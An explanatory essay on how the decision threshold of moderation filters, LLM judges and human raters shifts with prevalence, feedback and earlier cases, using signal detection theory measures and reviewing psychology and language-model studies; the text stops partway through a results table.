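# How a deployed AI system's decision threshold shifts with the cases it processes

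## What a decision threshold is and how its position is measured

Many organisations let software make the first decision on a case, such as whether to approve a loan, block a payment, take down a comment or refuse a request. Every such system has a decision threshold, the amount of evidence at which it switches from one decision to the other. A system with a lower threshold flags more cases. The threshold can move as the system processes thousands of similar cases, even when nobody edits its rules, and sometimes it should move. Showing that it has moved requires knowing where it was before. The usual tools for measuring its position come from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics from the 1950s about observers who must decide whether a faint signal is present.

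### The written rule, the setting and the effective line

People use the word "threshold" loosely, for three different things. A filter that flags comments on a news site for removal, for example, has a written rule, such as "no harassment". It may also have a numerical setting, such as 0.70, where the filter scores each comment between 0 and 1 and flags anything above that number. Finally, it has an effective threshold, which is the point at which it flags a comment half the time, whatever the rule or setting.

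OpenAI's moderation service has roughly this structure. OpenAI publishes a short definition of each category of harmful content. For each text or image, the service returns a score between 0 and 1 per category, along with a yes-or-no flag. Developers who want a stricter or looser line can apply their own cut-offs to the scores. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model that produces the scores, so these cut-offs may need recalibration over time.

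The effective threshold depends on the scores as much as on the cut-off. Suppose a filter's cut-off is 0.70, and an upgrade adds 0.05 to the score of every mildly rude comment. A comment that used to score 0.66 now scores 0.71, so the filter flags it. For mildly rude comments, the upgrade has the same effect as lowering the cut-off to 0.65. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, a study of how rewards bias perceptual choices, makes the general point that moving the criterion one way has the same effect on choices as moving the evidence the other way. An observer therefore can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the scores or the cut-off moved, but someone with access to the scores can find out by scoring an old comment again.

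A large language model that grades, moderates or approves items (an "LLM judge") often has no numerical threshold setting. It reads the rule and the comment and answers "flag" or "pass", so only its effective threshold can be measured.

### Separating the line from the skill

Signal detection theory models a decider as reducing each case to one number, the strength of the evidence for a violation, and flagging the case when that number exceeds a threshold $t$. Violating comments tend to produce higher numbers than acceptable ones, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold will produce mistakes. The hit rate $H$ is the share of violating comments that the filter flags, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of acceptable comments that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

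Two measures follow from these rates:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.50) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the average violating comment and the average acceptable one, in units of the groups' spread. The criterion $c$ is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between those two averages. It is positive if the filter leans toward not flagging comments and negative if it leans toward flagging them.

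To check the formulas, let scores be normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for acceptable comments and $d'$ for violating ones. If the threshold is at $t$, then $z(F) = -t$ and $z(H) = d' - t$. It follows that $z(H) - z(F) = d'$ and $-\frac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)] = t - d'/2$, which is how far the threshold sits above the midpoint between the two means.

Suppose the comment filter's scores average 0 for acceptable comments and 2 for violating ones, both with a standard deviation of 1 (an open-ended scale is more convenient here than one from 0 to 1). The prevalence, or share of incoming comments that should be flagged under the original standard, is 10%, and the threshold is 1.5. The filter then catches about 69% of violations and wrongly flags about 6.7% of acceptable comments, which gives $d' = 2$ and $c = 0.5$. Out of 1,000 comments, it catches 69 of the 100 violations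 and also flags 60 of the 900 acceptable comments. Nearly half of its flags are therefore mistakes, even though the threshold favors not flagging.

If the threshold falls to 1.0, the filter catches 84 of the 100 violations and wrongly flags 143 acceptable comments. It catches more violations than before, but its accuracy falls from 91% to 84%. Neither change means that the filter has become better or worse at telling the two kinds of comment apart, because $d'$ is still 2 and only $c$ has changed, from 0.5 to 0.

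Real models show the same ambiguity. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small language models on a benchmark that tests when to call an external tool. Their balanced accuracies are nearly identical, at 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely calls the tool even where it should, while the other calls it on most examples, including many where it should not.

Researchers have also applied the formulas to refusals, which are a kind of flagging. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) counted a refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and a refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. They ran 13 models on the same requests while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The average $c$ was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 with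 prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models had a lower $c$ with the prompts that stressed refusing. The kind of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in $c$ that other factors did not explain, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in $d'$. In the comment filter, a similar drop in $c$, from 0.5 to 0.25, would raise the hit rate from 69% to 77% and the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 10.6%.

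The study tested its three frontier models on samples of only 28 to 30 requests, so the result rests mainly on the ten open-weight models. It is still decent evidence that text unrelated to the case can shift a language model's decision threshold with little effect on its ability to tell cases apart.

### When c changes and the line does not

Because $c$ measures the threshold's distance from a midpoint, it changes when the midpoint moves, even if the threshold stays fixed. If the comment filter's threshold stays at 1.5 but acceptable comments become more heated, so that their average score rises from 0 to 0.5, the false-alarm rate climbs to 16%, $d'$ falls to 1.5, and $c$ drops from 0.5 to 0.25. By this measure the filter has become more willing to flag, even though its threshold is the same.

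Dong and colleagues object that the criterion measured on a benchmark with yes-or-no labels is relative to that benchmark's mix of examples, so criteria from different benchmarks are not comparable. The same problem arises when comparing criteria from this month's traffic and last month's. Evaluators can avoid it by testing the system each time on the same fixed set of cases, known as an anchor set.

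Authors also differ in where they put the zero. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of an observer with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 no-signal trials, and reports $c = 0.385$. He measures from the centre of the no-signal group, so his $c$ corresponds to $t$ in the comment filter. Measured from the midpoint, the same observer's $c$ is about −0.20. The choice of zero can therefore make the same observer look either reluctant or eager to report a signal.

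The assumption that both groups have the same spread is a more serious worry. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) had 31 professional airport screeners inspect bags first normally and then with instructions to be readier to report a threat. $d'$ fell, although the screeners' skill should have stayed the same. This is probably because prohibited items vary in difficulty and so produce more scattered evidence than harmless bags do. The appropriate correction depends on the ratio of the standard deviation for harmless bags to that for prohibited items, which was around 0.5 to 0.6.

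Language models seem to have a similar asymmetry. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models across 168,000 factual judgments and found ratios between 0.52 and 0.84.

Suppose the violating comments spread so widely that the ratio is 0.6. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 then reduces $d'$ by 0.2 with no loss of skill, and reduces $c$ by 0.4 instead of 0.5. The equal-spread formulas would still show the shift in the right direction, but they would understate its size and add a spurious decline in sensitivity.

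Small samples can also distort $c$. If a filter makes no false alarms, $z(F)$ is infinite, and the usual fix is to add half a case to each cell of the results table. The corrected false-alarm rate then depends on the sample size. It is 2.4% with no false alarms among 20 acceptable comments, and 0.25% with none among 200. This difference alone changes $c$ by about 0.4, which is a reason to keep sample sizes equal when comparing values of $c$.

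### The response curve of a single case

Hit rates and false-alarm rates describe groups of cases. It often helps to look at one comment and ask how likely the filter is to flag it. An LLM judge can give different answers to the same comment on different tries, since these models usually choose their words partly at random. If the comment's average position on the evidence scale is $x$, and its evidence varies from try to try with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

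$$P(\text{flag}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x - t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, the inverse of $z$. The result is an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% exactly where $x = t$. That crossing point is the effective threshold, and $\sigma$ determines how steeply the curve climbs through it. (The standard deviation of 1 within each group of comments already includes this try-to-try variation, along with the differences between comments.)

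With $\sigma = 0.3$ and a threshold of 1.5, the filter flags a comment at 1.5 half the time, one at 1.8 about 84% of the time and one at 1.2 about 16% of the time. These are borderline cases, which the same filter flags on some tries and passes on others. If the threshold falls to 1.2, the filter flags the comment at 1.5 about 84% of the time instead of 50%. The rate stays at practically zero for a comment at 0 and practically 100% for one at 3, so a test made up of clear cases would not detect a shift of this size.

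Dong and colleagues fitted curves of almost the same form to 44 open models. They asked each model whether it is wise to use a certain tool in a certain situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They used a rule to compute how much the tool would help, on a scale from −3 to +3, with the correct boundary at zero for every model. A model's sensitivity is the slope of its Yes-rate against that scale, and its criterion is the point where the curve crosses one half. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria on opposite sides of the boundary, at +2.18 and −1.10, so a routine version change can apparently move the criterion a long way.

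Their data also show that the smooth curve can mislead. The models responded to whether a tool helped or harmed, but hardly at all to how much: no model answered Yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. In 9 of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well, the Yes-rate never reached one half, so the crossing point exists only on the fitted curve, not in the model's answers. Anyone who reports an effective threshold should check that the observed Yes-rates fall on both sides of 50%.

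### When the line ought to move

A moving line is sometimes the right response to changed conditions. Suppose that the people who run the filter want to keep the total cost of its mistakes as low as possible, with a cost $C_{FA}$ for each false alarm and $C_{miss}$ for each miss, and let $\pi$ be the prevalence. Flagging a comment is worthwhile when the probability that it violates the rule, times the cost of missing it, exceeds the probability that it is acceptable, times the cost of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, this holds when the evidence is more likely to come from a violating comment than from an acceptable one by a factor of at least $\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{miss}}$. For two bell curves a distance $d'$ apart, that likelihood ratio at score $x$ is $e^{d'x - d'^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and solving for $x$ gives the cost-minimising threshold:

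$$t^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{miss}}\right]$$

For the comment filter, 1.5 is the right threshold if a miss costs about 3.3 times as much as a false alarm. (With equal costs it would be 2.1.) Holding those costs fixed and changing only the prevalence gives:

| Prevalence | Cost-minimising threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
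| 20% | 1.09 | 82% | 13.7% |
| 10% | 1.50 | 69% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 1.87 | 55% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 2.70 | 24% | 0.35% |

The threshold should rise as violations become rarer, because a high score is then more likely to come from an unusual but acceptable comment. However, the harm from missing a violation can favour a lower threshold. In Landy's example of baggage screeners, bombs are so rare that the prior odds favour a high threshold, but the consequences of missing one favour a low threshold. The formula adds the two effects, so the threshold's position depends on the size of each.

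The last row of the table shows how much the choice of threshold depends on the goal. At 1% prevalence, moving the threshold from 1.5 to 2.7 cuts the total cost per 1,000 comments from about 76 to 29, counting each false alarm as 1, but the filter then lets three quarters of violations through. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the cost figures reflect what people want from the filter. In *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) argue that a criterion can be optimal only for a stated outcome. A moderation team that wants to catch most threats is aiming for a different outcome from one that wants to minimize total cost.

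Other rules should not move with the caseload. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) contrasts ripe fruit with felonies and tumours. A shopper who finds few yellow bananas can reasonably start to count speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer who sees few violent crimes should not start to count jaywalking as assault.

The formula applies to tumours too, since a radiologist with an ambiguous scan should consider how common tumours are when deciding how much evidence to require, but this doesn't change what counts as a tumour. When the whole text of a comment is visible, as it often is, the only question is whether it meets the definition of a threat, so the number of threats other people posted this week is no reason to change the answer. It would also be unfair to give two people different verdicts on the same sentence because one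 posted it in a quiet week.

A single system may need both a fixed boundary and one that moves. For example, the definition of a threat can stay fixed while the cut-off for sending doubtful comments to a human reviewer changes with how common threats are and how many reviewers are available.

Threshold drift is a change in the effective threshold that nobody decided on. An adjustment is justified only if the rule's purpose allows the threshold to move, prevalence or costs have really changed, and someone chose how to respond to that change. A team can make this choice in advance by adopting a recalibration procedure. If the procedure works as intended, its adjustments are not drift, even though nobody approves each one. A shift that lands near $t^*$ by accident is still drift, because nothing will keep it there.

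The direction of a shift is only partial evidence of whether a threshold is following the formula. A threshold that falls as violations become rarer is moving against the formula, but one that rises may be either following it or drifting. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on how people detect rare targets, which found shifts in both directions, depending partly on whether people received feedback.

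### Where past cases can leave a trace

Earlier cases can shift the threshold only if something carries information from them into the present decision. In current systems, this can happen in four main places.

- The context is the text that a language model reads when it produces a verdict. If one long session covers many comments, the context includes the earlier comments and the model's own answers to them.
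- Stored memory holds past cases, verdicts or written lessons outside the model. Software retrieves some of them and inserts them into the context of a later case.
- A calibration layer sits between the model's score and the verdict. It may rescale the scores or reset the cut-off in the light of recent cases.
- The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. They change if developers retrain the model on cases that it has already decided.

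Dong and colleagues showed that a language model's criterion can change with or without a change in its weights. They first added a fixed direction to the internal activity of several models as they ran, without changing the weights. On the tool-calling benchmark, this raised the share of examples on which one model called the tool from 37% to 55% and lowered its $c$ from 0.39 to −0.13. They then trained four models to imitate their own altered copies, which shifted the criterion by changing the weights, with no significant change in sensitivity. These interventions were deliberate, so they don't show how often ordinary casework shifts the criterion.

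A system has none of these traces if its weights are frozen, its cut-off is fixed, and it starts each case with a fresh context and retrieves nothing from earlier ones. It treats its ten-thousandth comment as it would have treated the same comment on the first day, apart from random variation between tries. The share of comments it flags may still change as people post different things. Its threshold can still move if a supplier replaces the underlying model, but not because of the cases it has processed.

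## How people and models shift their line when target cases become rare

When violations become rarer, the threshold that minimises expected loss rises. People often lower theirs instead, flagging cases they used to pass. In other tasks they raise it, sometimes so far that they miss a third or more of the targets. Both effects matter for automated systems, partly because people supply many of the labels used to train and test them. Some of the proposed explanations could also apply to any decision-maker, human or not, that retains some information from earlier cases.

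### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

Levari and colleagues ran seven experiments, all with Harvard students. In the simplest one, 21 participants saw 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and pressed a key to call each dot "blue" or "not blue". The colours ran from very purple to very blue, and the researchers split this range at its midpoint. For one group, half the dots came from the blue side throughout. For the other, the blue share was 50% for the first 200 dots, fell in steps to 40%, 28% and 16%, and stayed at 6% from dot 351 onwards. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right.

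The researchers compared each group's answers to the same colours in the first 200 trials and the last 200. In the stable group, the two response curves were almost identical. In the other group, they differed in the middle of the colour range. Participants now called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, so their effective threshold had fallen. Levari and his colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change. They did not calculate $d'$ or $c$, since there is no objectively correct answer to whether a bluish-purple dot is blue.

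The other experiments varied the procedure or the material:

| What people judged | People analysed | What the researchers varied | Borderline cases late in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 39 | They warned participants that blue dots would become rarer | More called blue |
| Dots | 91 | They told some participants to be consistent, and offered some of these a prize | More called blue |
| Dots | 37 | For some participants, the blue share dropped from 50% to 6% at once | More called blue |
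| Dots | 22 | The blue share rose from 6% to 50% | Fewer called blue |
| 800 faces | 48 | The share of threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | More called threats |
| 240 research proposals | 84 | The share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | More rejected |

The sudden drop produced about the same shift as the gradual one, so a slow change that escapes notice can't be the whole explanation.

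The prize was $10 for each of the five most consistent participants. Levari and colleagues report a coefficient for the change of 22.0 with no special instruction, 27.8 with the instruction to be consistent, and 15.3 with both the instruction and the prize. This coefficient measures how much the link between colour and answer changed over the session, relative to the stable group, so it is only a rough guide to how far the line moved. The results suggest that asking people to be consistent did not help, and that the small prize may have reduced the effect a little but did not remove it.

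The experiment with research proposals is the closest to content moderation, because participants read short texts and applied a norm to them. They played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected each study. Several hundred online raters had already scored how acceptable each proposal was. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it was a natural remedy for itching, and record their reaction. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

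### Rare targets in visual search

Research on visual search had already found the opposite pattern. In these tasks, people look for an item among others, such as a weapon in a packed bag or a tumour in a scan. When targets are rare, searchers miss a larger share of them and usually raise fewer false alarms, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when the researchers changed only the prevalence.

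Their meta-analysis, published in July 2026, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets on 1–30% of trials with one with targets on 40–60%. The effect on the criterion was $g = -1.80$, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. Hedges' $g$ expresses a difference in standard deviations, here mostly the variation between participants, so this doesn't mean that $c$ itself changed by 1.8. The calculation subtracts the low-prevalence criterion from the medium-prevalence one, so the negative sign means that people were less ready to report a target when targets were rare, and the effect was large. The effect on sensitivity was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so there is no clear sign that it changed.

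The criterion shift also grew with the gap in prevalence, by about 0.054 in $g$ for each percentage point. A 45-point gap would therefore produce a shift about 1.1 larger than a 25-point gap. Neither the observers' expertise nor the image type made a significant difference.

The true average is probably somewhat smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often happens when weak results go unpublished, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. But the direction looks secure, because they expect 95% of future studies to fall between −3.50 and −0.10, entirely below zero.

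People searching a cluttered image, unlike people judging a single dot, also have to decide when to stop looking. They stop sooner when targets are rare, so they miss some targets because they never look at them. This could explain why the two lines of research disagree, but later experiments produced both effects with the same simple dots by changing only the feedback people got after each answer.

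### Feedback and what it tells people about rarity

*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) compared the task with and without feedback. When participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, they called fewer ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rare. Without feedback, they tended to call more ambiguous dots blue, although this result was less reliable.

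A likely reason is that people learn from feedback how common the targets are. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) make this argument in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. Suppose a moderator passes 94 of 100 comments and hears that nearly all those verdicts were correct. She can conclude that violations are rare and demand more evidence before flagging the next comment. Without feedback, the same 94 passes could mean that violations are rare or that she has become too lenient. If she suspects she has become too lenient, she will start flagging comments she would have passed before.

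Other evidence fits this account. According to Lyu and colleagues, people also become more conservative without any feedback if they are told that targets are rare or know it from their work. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which searchers became more willing to report a target after researchers told them that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses. In a mammography task, feedback after each block that exaggerated the number of misses reversed the usual low-prevalence effect.

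In the meta-analysis, feedback after every trial enlarged the conservative shift by 0.97 in $g$, with a wide interval of 0.08 to 1.86. Summaries at the end of a block had no reliable effect. That comparison had only six estimates, all from one publication, so it is unclear whether feedback must be immediate to enlarge the shift.

*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) has the largest single dataset. On a phone app that runs image-labelling contests, 803 people judged whether photographs of skin lesions showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 images, with melanoma in 20% or 50% of them, and came with or without feedback after each answer. With feedback, people were clearly more conservative in the low-prevalence blocks. Without it, the average criterion was 0.34 at high prevalence and 0.31 at low prevalence. The difference is in the direction the original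 dot experiments would predict, but it is small enough to be chance ($p = 0.47$).

Wolfe mainly studied how one block affected the next. After a low-prevalence block with feedback, people stayed more conservative in the next block, whatever its prevalence, and after a high-prevalence block with feedback they were more liberal. These carry-over effects were modest, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, but just as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first. The delay between blocks, which could be a day or more, made no significant difference. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. A moderator's current line may therefore depend on the mix of cases she saw when she last received feedback, such as in training, even if that mix has since changed.

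The blast-cell study tested whether expertise protects people from the low-prevalence effect. Participants judged images of single cells, some of them blast cells, which are abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukaemia. In the novice experiment, 25 people completed two runs of 360 images, one with feedback and one without. In each run, half of the first 120 images and a fifth of the remaining 240 came from the blast-cell categories. Among the twelve novices who received feedback first, the criterion rose sharply in that run when blast cells became rare, but barely moved in the later run without feedback, from 0.89 to 0.91. In a parallel experiment, medical professionals showed a smaller low-prevalence effect with feedback and little or none without it.

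The twelve novices carried a conservative criterion over from the run with feedback, and it stayed high even when half the cells were blasts. Their flat criterion is therefore weak evidence about people who have never had feedback on the task.

Still, it fits a broader pattern in which withholding feedback removes the conservative shift without producing a liberal one. Caruso and colleagues report the same outcome in a study of road hazards in driving videos. Results are mixed for face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person. The review by Lyu and colleagues includes one face-matching study without feedback that found a liberal shift, another that found a small one and a third that found no significant change.

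The study with no significant change was *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020), in which people compared faces with ID cards when 20%, 50% or 80% of the cards belonged to someone else. Feedback made the low-prevalence effect worse in these experiments, but it affected people's ability to tell matches from mismatches as well as their criterion.

Feedback therefore only partly determines which of the two effects occurs. When targets are rare, feedback after each case fairly reliably makes people more conservative. Without it, people become clearly more liberal mainly when judging colours, facial expressions or ethical questions, where the category has no sharp external standard. Lyu and colleagues point out this difference between tasks but note that nobody has tested it systematically. If it holds up, a rule such as "no harassment" would be more prone to concept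 change than a rule such as "no links to these 50 websites".

At work, people often get feedback on only some of their decisions. Wolfe observes that airport screeners soon learn whether a suspicious bag was harmless, because a colleague opens it, but they probably never hear about a weapon they missed. Comment moderators are in a similar position if they learn of their mistakes mostly through appeals from people whose comments they removed. The laboratory comparison between full feedback and none does not show how one-sided feedback would shift people's thresholds.

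### Judging each case by its rank

Feedback may explain when the liberal shift disappears, but not what produces it. The main candidate is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965. On this theory, people judge an item by its place among the items they have recently seen. They combine its position between the lowest and highest recent values with its rank, meaning the share of recent items that lie below it:

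$$J(x) = w \cdot \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} + (1 - w) \cdot F(x)$$

Here $x$ is the item's value, $F(x)$ is the share of recent items below $x$, and $w$ is the weight people put on the range.

Suppose the dots run from 0 (very purple) to 100 (very blue), range and rank count equally ($w = 0.5$), and a person says "blue" whenever $J$ exceeds 0.5. A dot at 40 lies 40% of the way along the range. While half of all dots are blue, 40% of recent dots lie below it, so $J = 0.40$ and the person says "not blue". If the blue share falls to 6%, the dot's position in the range stays the same, but 94% of dots now fall between 0 and 50, so about 75% of recent dots lie below it. $J$ rises to 0.58, and the person says "blue".

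Repeating the calculation for every colour shows that the effective threshold falls from 50 to about 35. Only the comparison set has changed. The dots look the same as before, and the person's internal rule is still "say blue above 0.5". The shift is a form of contrast, since a run of purple dots makes the current one seem bluer.

The theory explains why warnings and instructions did so little, since the comparison would happen automatically. It also makes a testable prediction, which Albrecht and Spektor explain in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*: if the rare category also becomes more extreme, ambiguous items fall lower in the range, which should offset their higher rank. In the example, letting the few remaining blue dots run up to 200 instead of 100 raises the threshold from 35 to 42, which undoes about half of the shift. In an experiment published in 2022, Levari found that stretching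 the range of the rare category reduced or eliminated the effect.

The theory does not easily explain some social judgments. In studies that Albrecht and Spektor review, changes in the prevalence of thin bodies shifted young women's judgments of body size. Young men's judgments shifted with the prevalence of muscular bodies but not thin ones. If only ranges and ranks mattered, both kinds of change should have moved the men's threshold. Albrecht and Spektor suggest that stereotypes and other learned expectations determine where the effect appears.

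### Habits carried from one verdict to the next

The shift could also occur because each judgment affects the next. Psychologists have long known that the previous item and the previous answer can both influence a judgment, and that they can have opposite effects. A purple dot may make the next dot look bluer, which is called contrast. A person who has just answered "not blue" may also be inclined to repeat that answer, which is called assimilation.

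In the earlier example with dots from 0 to 100, the average dot drops from 50 to 28 when the blue share falls from 50% to 6%. If the threshold moves by 60% of any change in the recent average, it falls from 50 to about 37, nearly the same shift as in the range-frequency example.

Adding a tendency to repeat answers can shrink the liberal shift or reverse it. If this tendency raises the threshold by 0.2 points for every percentage point by which recent "blue" answers fall short of 50%, the threshold settles at about 43, so the liberal shift is smaller but still there. If it raises the threshold by 0.5 points instead, the threshold settles at about 59, which is above where it started, and the person flags fewer borderline dots than before.

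These weights are invented, but they show that small habits from trial to trial can add up to a lasting shift as long as the new mix of cases persists, without anyone revising their idea of what "blue" means. The same two habits can produce either concept change or a conservative shift, depending on which is stronger.

The experiment with the stretched range favours range-frequency theory. In the version based on the recent average, letting the rare blue dots run up to 200 raises the average only from 28 to 31, because there are so few of them, and the threshold by less than 2 points. That is too little to explain an effect that shrinks a lot or vanishes, unless extreme dots have much more influence than ordinary ones. A closer test would compare answers to the same borderline dot after a blue dot and after a purple one, within the period of low prevalence. The answers should differ clearly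 if they depend on habits from the last few trials, but hardly at all if they depend on how the dot ranks against hundreds of others.

How to correct the shift depends on its cause. If the last few cases cause it, including some clear violations shortly before each borderline case would help. If people rank cases against a long history, the mix of cases across that whole history would have to change.

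### A small recurrent network

Albrecht and Spektor (2025) tested whether learning from a sequence is enough to produce concept change. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older type of neural network that reads inputs in order and carries information from one to the next. Their network had a single memory unit, though they report similar results for larger ones. Each input was a sequence of five numbers between 0 and 1, and the network learned to classify the last number as low or high, with the boundary at 0.5. In the main version of the experiment, the first 500 training examples were balanced, and in the last 500 only 10% of the numbers came from the upper half of the range.

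They then tested the trained network without feedback. On balanced data it did equally well on both categories. On unbalanced data it found practically all cases of the common category but only 61% of the rare one, and 99% of the cases it assigned to the rare category belonged there. They conclude that the network favoured the common category, the opposite of what people do in the dot experiment. One would expect a system that learns to minimise errors to favour the common category.

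The network's threshold may not have moved at all. During training, the label was partly random near the boundary, so a number slightly below 0.5 often got the "high" label. The researchers say they counted a test case as "high" only if its number was at least 0.5. Under that rule, if 10% of the numbers came from the upper half, about 100 of the 999 test cases should be "high". Their results list 161, which is close to the roughly 155 that the random labels would produce, since those also mark some numbers from the lower half as "high".

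If the test did use the random labels, a network with its threshold fixed at 0.5 would find only about 60% of the "high" cases, because the rest lie below 0.5. This nearly matches the reported 61%. The reported figures also imply that the network classified about 99 cases as high, nearly the number expected to lie above 0.5.

The simulation is therefore good evidence that this network did not start to over-flag when the high category became rare, but weak evidence that it shifted the other way. It also provides little evidence about large language models, which differ from this network in size, training and the amount of earlier text they can use.

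### Giving language models a base rate

Operators can tell a language model how common violations are. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested how models use this kind of information. The test covered six open-weight base models, which are trained only to predict text, and their post-trained versions, which are trained further to act as assistants. The models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The prompt included a statement that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI-generated.

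Laubrock did not rely on the models' one-word answers alone. He compared the probabilities that a model gave to "AI" and "human" as the next word, and took the logarithm of their ratio, the log-odds. Bayes' rule says exactly how far this number should move. The log-odds after reading a text are the sum of the evidence in the text and the log-odds before reading it. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changes only the second part, by

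$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 \approx 2.77$$

An ideal judge would therefore shift by 2.77 on every text, however clear or ambiguous it is. A text equally typical of human and AI writing would go from a 20% to an 80% probability of being AI-written. In a comment filter with $d' = 2$, the same change in prevalence would lower the cost-minimising threshold by about 1.4 on the evidence scale. A filter that used only half the information would lower it by 0.7.

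When given a stated base rate, base models shifted their answers by less than the ideal amount, and most post-trained models shifted theirs by more. The further training that makes models useful as assistants thus seems to turn under-reaction into over-reaction. An operator who writes "violations are currently rare" into a prompt might therefore raise the model's threshold by more than the ideal amount.

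The stated share moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, while sensitivity stayed roughly constant, as signal detection theory assumes. But the models were already poor at judging authorship. With the plain prompt, 23 of 36 combinations of model and text collection produced the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. If a model's criterion starts far to one side, a shift of 2.77 can leave every answer unchanged.

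The wording of the question could also matter a great deal. On short chat messages, one base model answered "AI" 89% of the time when the two options were in one order and never when they were reversed. Laubrock averaged over both orders to remove this effect, but an operator using a single fixed prompt would not. It is not known how strongly the models would react to a base rate in a task they do well, such as spotting obvious threats.

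The model in this experiment also read the base rate in a sentence, which differs from encountering few violations. The students in the dot experiments had only the dots to go on. Neither Laubrock's study nor the LSTM simulation tested a language model over a long session in which the target category gradually became rare.

To run that experiment, a researcher could have a model moderate several hundred comments in one context, lower the share of violations partway through, and place the same borderline comments near the beginning and the end. The researcher would also need a second session with a constant share of violations, because a longer context might change the verdicts by itself. Finally, the model's earlier answers would have to vary independently of the comments, so that the results could separate the effect of contrast with earlier comments from a tendency to repeat earlier verdicts.

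## How earlier cases in the same context change a language model's verdict

Moderation teams often put many comments into one context to save money, because the model then processes the instructions once instead of once per comment. They can send the comments one at a time in a conversation, where the model answers each before it receives the next, or in a batch, where a single prompt contains perhaps 25 comments and the model writes 25 verdicts in a row. In both cases, the verdict on a borderline comment can depend on the other comments in the context. In the studies that show the direction of this shift, models mostly approved more borderline cases after rejections than after approvals, which is a form of contrast. Most of the shift appears within a few cases, and starting a new context removes it.

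### Why one verdict can depend on another

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). It computes the probability of each possible next token from all the text in front of it. When it reaches the verdict on the twelfth comment in a batch, that text includes the rules, all 25 comments and the eleven verdicts it has already written. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, write the probability of a whole set of verdicts as

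$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=0}^{k-1} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the text of all $k$ comments, $y_t$ is the verdict on comment $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the verdicts before it. Xie and Alanwar distinguish two ways the other comments can affect a verdict: directly (the text channel) and through the verdicts the model gave them (the verdict channel). A conversation works nearly the same way, except the model has read only the comments up to the current one.

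Training may teach a model to judge each comment separately, but this calculation doesn't guarantee it. The model can't go back and revise a verdict, so a mistake on the third comment becomes part of the input for every later comment.

### Verdicts after a run of approvals or rejections

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested twelve models with 84,088 calls. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each domain had 21 test items, with seven clearly good, seven ambiguous and seven clearly bad. Each model judged every item alone, and again after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 questions and answers. The answers in a history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit wrote the histories in advance with correct answers, so a history of mostly "no" answers also contained mostly bad items.

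The direction of the result needs some care. Temkit scores each shift so that a positive number means a move towards the history's prevailing answer, and for balanced histories towards "no". The average score is −0.054, which the paper nevertheless describes as conformity. Its results for the separate histories show what happened:

| Earlier answers | Reported score | What the score tracks | Change in "yes" answers |
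|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | Share of "no" | +11.3 points |
| Half "no", half "yes" | −0.101 | Share of "no" | +10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | Share of "yes" | +5.3 points |

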